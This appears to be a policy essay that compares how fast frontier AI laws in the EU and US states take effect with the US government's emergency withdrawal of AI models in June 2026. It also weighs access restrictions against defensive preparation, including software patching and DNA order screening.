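Frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States have taken anywhere from one year to more than five to be enforced after they were first proposed. But in June 2026, the US government took two models off the market in a single evening.

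### How long legislation takes

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | First duties apply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 (the Act as a whole) | June 2024 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Documentation for all such models; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Precautions against catastrophic misuse and a means of shutting a model down |
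| California SB 53 | January 2025; main duties added in July | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reached the governor in June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Much the same as California, plus yearly independent audits |

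The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added them to its version in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The duties began to apply 26 months later, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

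California needed two attempts to regulate advanced AI. The first, SB 1047, originally would have required developers to predict a model's abilities before training it and certify the prediction under penalty of perjury. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a critique from a Washington think tank, pointed out that *Frontier AI Regulation* itself calls such predictions very difficult. Legislators softened the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

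The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrow bill that mainly protected whistleblowers. He added the transparency duties in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor signed SB 53 in September, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties went from proposal to force in under six months, the fastest of any in the table. Carrying them out takes longer, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes choices that California still faced in implementing the law more than a year after passing it.

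New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, with a ban on releasing models that pose certain risks. The governor signed it six months later, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026). The amendments removed the ban and a requirement for independent audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that New York "quietly stripped" the audits after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence.

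Illinois then adopted the audits that New York had dropped. Much of the technology industry lobbied against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028, 18 months after the governor signed the law.

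The three state laws are modest, since none requires a licence to train or release a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares them, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The strictest bill failed, and New York's passed after losing its strictest parts, which suggests that modest rules pass more easily. A legislature would probably need longer to pass a licensing system than California needed for SB 53.

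When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, California's law was the only one in the table that a government could enforce. It required Anthropic to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but gave no official the power to delay a release.

### Attempts to override or postpone the laws

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. At the end of the year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

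President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Its stated rationale is that excessive state regulation will produce 50 different sets of rules, which would be especially hard on start-ups (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the administration singles out New York's RAISE Act when defending the plan.

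States had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). But the frontier laws are similar to one another, so the complaint about 50 sets of rules fits them poorly. A comparison by KPMG (2026) shows that California, New York and Illinois all reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups those duties. The three laws also use the same definition of a frontier model, based on training compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports signs that the industry is beginning to treat them as one standard.

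An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act the same month or Illinois from passing its own law the following summer. A federal statute could override all three state laws, but Congress would have to agree on a replacement. Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want stronger AI rules than the president does, and he can veto their bills. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes this as an opening for a light federal law, but it could also result in no law.

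The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

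High-risk duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so the postponement has little direct effect on the misuse of frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Still, the postponement shows that a statutory start date can change at the last moment, and preparing the standards behind a rule can take longer than writing the rule.

### What the US government did in June 2026

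Mythos Preview changed the White House's position within about two months. The administration planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but cancelled the signing at the last minute. Some of those executives opposed the order, and the president also had doubts. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the main change from a leaked draft to the final text was to cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

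The president signed the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It directs agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify, because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

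The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the order: developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a danger, and there is no new money. The Brennan Center (2026) added that the order does not specify who will staff the testing.

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone within hours.

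The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons, chips and other sensitive goods abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that new export rules usually go through public consultation, but the department can skip this by sending a single company a letter saying it now needs a licence. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

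The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came out while those controls were still in place. The White House asked OpenAI to offer it only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and released the model to the public two days later.

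### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal journal Lawfare in October, describes the result as a de facto licensing system, an argument Conner had made in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. On this view, the framework is voluntary in name only, because although OpenAI could have refused to limit GPT-5.6, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

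GPT-5.6's release seems closer to licensing than Fable 5's, because OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 without approval, and the government intervened three days later, which looks more like a product recall. Neither company had a published standard or a way to appeal, which a licensing system normally provides. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly calls the arrangement the worst version of licensing, because the government acts arbitrarily and after the fact.

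Agencies finished the framework in early August, but the White House said it would not publish it. Two months later, Conner still could not determine which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy creates opportunities for abuse. Conner imagines a president who lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. The Center for American Progress is a longstanding critic of Trump, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

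Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the public part of the framework does not restrict open-weight models once a developer has released them. The same week, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Even then, a voluntary scheme would need Chinese developers to cooperate, and they have little to gain from pleasing Washington. The administration has considered other measures, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

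Congress may also find it hard to fill the gap. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The Commerce Department was able to remove Fable 5 in an evening because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. Four days later, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was weaker, but if it had been as dangerous as Fable 5, the US government could not have withdrawn it by letter, because the weights were already public.

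### What speed costs

The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around one of the model's safeguards. David Sacks, who had led White House AI policy, said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

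Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. If that is right, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic is not neutral, but the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Mandatory testing before the launch could have settled this while the model was still private.

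The order was also too broad because it was rushed. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a commercial product. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5, in most cases for at least two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was weak too. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, targeted the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated using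 a model as receiving an export. However, someone who sends a question to Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

Acting fast may also have helped. Anthropic says the dispute ended with a stronger safeguard, which the company built with the government's help in under three weeks. If the government made a mistake, it also corrected it quickly, as Collingridge would have wanted, but it did so by choice. If officials had kept the controls, Anthropic's main recourse would have been a lawsuit lasting months or years.

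### What delay costs

Legislation avoids most of these problems. Its text is public, it applies to every company above the threshold, and courts know what they are enforcing. But passing it takes time, which can be compared with the lag before a capability reaches open-weight models. Based on evidence from earlier models, that lag is four to ten months.

Suppose that a dangerous capability appears in a closed model, and that a government spends E months gathering evidence and R months making a rule. If the lag is L months, anyone can download the capability for

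E + R − L

months before the rule begins. A negative result means that the rule arrives in time. The table gives the result for a government that starts writing immediately (E = 0) and for one that first waits eight months for the results of a trial like Active Site's (E = 8).

| Rule-making time | Months too late if drafting starts at once | Months too late after an eight-month trial |
|---|---|---|
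| 6 months (SB 53's main duties) | 0–2 | 4–10 |
| 12 months (SB 53 from its first draft) | 2–8 | 10–16 |
| 22 months (RAISE Act) | 12–18 | 20–26 |
| 26 months (EU duties, from Parliament's text) | 16–22 | 24–30 |

Only the fastest of these laws could have arrived before the open-weight models, and only if legislators had begun drafting at once. California's process looks faster than it was, because SB 53 built on a year of argument over SB 1047. A legislature moving at New York's pace would have to propose its rule, based on a forecast, 12 to 18 months before the capability first appeared anywhere.

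A rule that comes too late for the first dangerous capability can still govern companies' own services, and it will be in force when the next such capability arrives.

A government can reduce its dependence on forecasts by legislating for emergencies in advance. The statute would go through the slow legislative process once, and officials could then restrict a particular model within days under published standards. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to create such an emergency process. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous releases. Conner would limit each restriction to a fixed period, require the government to disclose it, let courts review it, and perhaps let Congress overturn it. Members of Congress introduced two early versions of such a law in the summer of 2026, the Frontier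 Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

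## Restricting access or preparing defences

An emergency law can make a company take a model off its servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The months before a dangerous capability spreads are therefore important, and specialists disagree about how to use them. Supporters of nonproliferation want to keep the capability out of most hands for as long as possible. Their critics want to use the time to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from an attack.

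The choice between restricting access and preparing defences affects when rules should begin. Controls meant to contain a capability have to be working before it exists. Work on defences can start later and still reduce the harm, but defences take time to build, so the people building them need early warning.

### Guarding chips, weights and services

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) model their plan on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They think that great powers can deter one another from reckless AI projects, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can obtain. Rival states share an interest in these limits. The United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China to control weapons of mass destruction, out of self-preservation.

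The plan starts with chips, which are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects. A company selling advanced chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Manufacturers could also make chips that report their location and stop working if someone smuggles them abroad.

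The plan also calls for protecting model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or an insider acting out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to stop the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies rely on. They think a public release of dangerous weights could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because a release would let terrorists use the model too. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

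The plan relies on safeguards for models that companies offer as a service. Models would refuse dangerous requests, filters would catch some of what the models missed, and scientists could access sensitive abilities after proving their identity. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing would suit AI developers, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They suggest presuming a developer partly liable if someone uses its model to cause serious harm.

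The weakest part of the plan is the claim that restricting access to chips limits what terrorists can do with AI. The evidence for this claim is a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. But the compute needed to reach a given score falls every year, and running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that society is not ready, but she objects to making indefinite containment the main response.

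She distinguishes between two policy targets. A frontier target is the most advanced models at any given time. Training them keeps getting more expensive, so a rule aimed at them always covers a small number of developers. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to train, but later ones get cheaper, so a rule aimed at the ability has to cover more people every year. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

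Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

The same thing happens with chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 195,000 chips for 100 days. If the compute needed to match the resulting model falls sixfold a year, the same 100-day job would take about 900 of those chips after three years and 25 after five. Eight chips, which fit in a basement, would be enough after about five and a half years, or about nine if the compute needed falls only threefold a year. Inspectors can find a building that holds 195,000 chips, but to find eight they would have to monitor a large part of the computer market.

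Toner therefore proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power and water operators improve their security, and plan for recovery from a major cyber attack. They could encourage security companies to build the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease more closely. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

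Better forecasts and tests would lengthen the buffer by letting society start preparing sooner, and limited restrictions would lengthen it by postponing the day when anyone can get the capability. Toner supports both, including keeping new frontier models private for a time. She also supports some of the nonproliferation measures when they target frontier development. Export controls can limit how many actors build the huge data centres that frontier training needs, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

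Some people argue that defenders will always be safe because they will have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but somebody still has to use the better model to develop a vaccine or a security product and then get it into use.

She concedes that her approach could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could overwhelm the defences if the buffer is very short or if infrastructure operators cannot change their practices. Researchers might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

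In practice, people who favour restricting access and people who favour preparing defences disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which is roughly what she wants. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to stop some capabilities from ever becoming public.

### Extraordinary interventions

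Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend resilience on grounds of liberty as well as effectiveness. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They name three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

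The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had all three. A statute against releasing certain weights would have only the first two, because a legislature would have debated it. A developer's choice to limit its own release is not a government restriction.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on earlier disputes over dangerous information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became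 the basis of online banking and commerce.

These precedents show that a government can overestimate a technology's danger and underestimate its benefits. But they are imperfect comparisons for AI, because someone with a bomb manual still has to do all the work, whereas an AI agent can carry out most of a computer intrusion itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a contrary case, in which Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

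Their practical argument is stronger. Nuclear controls work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and governments had to build the control system only once. The methods for building AI are well known, and open-weight models follow closed ones within months. A government determined to contain AI would have to move from voluntary testing to licences, limits on open-weight models and perhaps controls on where researchers may work. If it relied entirely on restricting access, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat its efforts.

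Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and admit that governments have neglected the alternative, resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, and voters may like seeing those companies pay for the risks they create. Relying on resilience is therefore a gamble unless government becomes more competent.

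*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes a global tax on AI products, based on how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The revenue would fund work to detect and stop weapons programmes, and developers could reduce their tax by contributing to that work themselves. But nobody can yet measure a model's contribution to the risk precisely enough to tax it, and a global tax would probably take longer to agree on than any of the laws passed so far.

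### Where defences can break the chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes them as given and acts on the other three.

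Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. In a cyber attack on a power grid, police cooperation that helps catch attackers is avoidance, repairing flaws in the grid's software is defence, and backup generators in hospitals are a remedy. Similarly, governments respond to climate change by trying to cut emissions and by building flood defences.

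To adapt, a society has to assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Knowing what to do is often not enough. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known.

### Patching software

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, someone has to confirm that it is real, the program's maintainers have to write a fix, called a patch, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install the patch.

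Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

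Finding software flaws is now easier than fixing them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The queue then grew. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked about 6,000 by hand (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It had checked roughly 1,000 a month since the launch, and at that pace the rest would take almost two years. Anthropic has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agree to receive them, which shifts the checking to the maintainers without reducing it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined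 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic claimed to have found a total of 37,966 flaws by 2 November. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in its public record and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in early September. The record is incomplete, however. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) points out that in September Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes, while the detailed record gave 202. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the record also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The public figures therefore show that volunteer-run software is far behind on fixes, but not how much Glasswing has achieved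 overall.

Companies that own their code can move much faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool, which uses a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

A fix protects only the organisations that install it. The credit rating company Moody's found that half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting remained open after 87 days, and half of other flaws after 107 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data come from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and practice may have changed since. Attackers are much quicker. Among serious flaws that were used in attacks, the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between announcement and first use (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

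Defenders can repair the most likely targets first, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found this pattern in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, and Rapid7 counted 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026, a tiny fraction of those announced. AI may weaken this advantage by making it easier to exploit flaws that were not worth an expert's time, but there was little sign of that by autumn 2026. AI played an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports Rapid7 followed, and VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic.

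In its first real test, a buffer lasted less than five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but less than three months later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a close match.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from suppliers, and some make their own with a benchtop machine. Screening means that suppliers check who the customer is and whether the order contains a dangerous sequence. This avoidance measure works whether or not the customer used AI, and it targets the physical steps that even a well-informed attacker has to complete.

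For years, American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included screening rules, which Toner cites as the kind of measure she has in mind. The first binding requirement came on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will not apply in full until October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*.

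Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the agency in charge has enough money to carry it out in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but points out that it covers only people with federal funding. He hopes suppliers will extend screening to all their customers, since lone attackers are unlikely to hold a government grant. Congress could require this. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, says the legal text already exists.

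The delay is hard to blame on political opposition. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds support for screening in both parties and in the industry, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. If suppliers have to meet American standards to sell in the American market, some may apply them elsewhere, even without a treaty.

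Specialists expect the work to take several more years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

The warning came much earlier, in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. Later laboratory results suggest that the models of the time gave novices only modest help, so governments may have had more time than they expected. They still took more than a year after the warning to adopt a partial rule.

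Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks screening is necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

### What a short delay buys

Open-weight models usually follow closed ones within four to ten months. Writing a fix takes about two weeks, and half of organisations then need 107 days or more to install it. For those organisations, the total is at least about four months, the short end of the range, not counting the months a flaw may wait for someone to confirm it. Defenders will therefore rarely finish before a capability spreads, but they can complete part of the work.

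Extra time lets organisations fix more flaws. If fixes are ready on the first day and organisations install the same fraction of the remaining fixes each day, with half installed after 107 days, the share of flaws still open after d days is 0.5^(d/107).

| Length of the buffer | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 46 per cent |
| 4 months and two weeks | 42 per cent |
| 6 months | 31 per cent |
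| 10 months | 14 per cent |

A two-week delay, as with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, gives defenders time to fix an extra 4 per cent of flaws, and a two-month delay 15 per cent. The real gains may be smaller, because some organisations never install updates. In *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, Zorz (2026) reports that at least 86 per cent of the serious flaws still open across 1,293 companies were more than 90 days old. A short delay helps most when developers tell defenders what is coming and give them the model first, which is why Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages.

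In the formula, halving the installation time also has the same effect as doubling the buffer. If half of organisations installed fixes within 54 days, the share still without them after four months would fall from 46 to 21 per cent. A government that can't delay a foreign open-weight model can still pay hospitals and water companies to update their software sooner.

A short delay helps DNA screening much less. The American policy's 340-day phase-in is longer than a ten-month buffer, and the goals for 2030 are years away. Postponing one model's release by a few weeks makes little difference to such a long programme, so work on screening has to start well before the dangerous model appears.

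## The argument for waiting until the danger is shown

Early preparation is easier to defend than early regulation. Updating a hospital's software is useful even if no attack comes, but a rule against a danger that never arises imposes burdens without any benefit. Some critics of AI regulation therefore want legislators to wait until someone has demonstrated that a model can help a person cause a catastrophe.

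Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defended this view in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argued that hunches about AI's future, his own included, are not a good enough basis for law. Several AI research booms had ended in disappointment, and another disappointment might be close. If dangerous models did appear, legislators could use that evidence to write a better bill. Ball thought the federal government was better suited to the job than California, and the evidence would probably push it to act too.

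Supporters of SB 1047 objected that by then it would be too late. Ball replied that they would be right only if three things were all true:

1. Future models leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like $500 million in damage.
2. Those models escape control by at least one of four routes:
   - (a) a leading developer publishes the weights from the start;
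   - (b) the developer of a closed model controls it poorly;
   - (c) developers of open-weight models quickly follow with one that is just as dangerous;
   - (d) a malicious actor trains one.
3. Governments stay passive while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

### Multiplying the premises

Waiting is a mistake only if three premises are all true: there is a leap, a model can escape control, and governments are passive. The chance of all three is lower than the chance of any one. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a leap at 50 per cent and the chance of passive governments at 20 per cent. A model can escape control by any of the four routes, and if each has an independent 16 per cent chance of opening, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. On these figures, waiting has only a 5 per cent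 chance of being a mistake, even though the reader thinks a leap is as likely as not.

This multiplication is valid only if the premises are independent, and they probably aren't. Fast progress makes a leap more likely, gives followers better tools for catching up and leaves governments less time. The table assumes that fast and slow progress are equally likely. The average probability of each premise is the same as before, but the chance that all three hold is almost three times as high.

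| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models leap | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Models escape control | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Governments stay passive | 35 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| All three | 28 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 14 per cent |

Dependence can also lower the risk. A sudden leap may frighten a government into acting, which is what Ball expected.

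The word "passive" is a bigger problem, because a government that works hard on a rule but finishes after the model has spread leaves people about as exposed as one that did nothing. Most frontier AI laws have taken longer than the four to ten months that open-weight models usually take to catch up. If the third premise were "governments act too late", with a chance of 90 per cent under fast progress and 50 per cent under slow progress, the chance that all three premises hold would rise to 37 per cent.

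The right policy also depends on the stakes. A 5 per cent chance of $500 million in damage, the smallest catastrophe on Ball's list, is an expected loss of $25 million. That could justify a cheap rule that prevents the damage, but not an expensive one.

### What had happened by late 2026

Ball found the leap the most believable premise, because the damage from a cyber attack depends on the target's value as well as the attacker's skill. Cyber capabilities did leap in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the earlier trend. At the end of August, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

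Harm has been slower to follow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) re-examined his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He had made the claim a few weeks before "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical software flaws. He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous and conceded that "fine" might understate the expensive work ahead.

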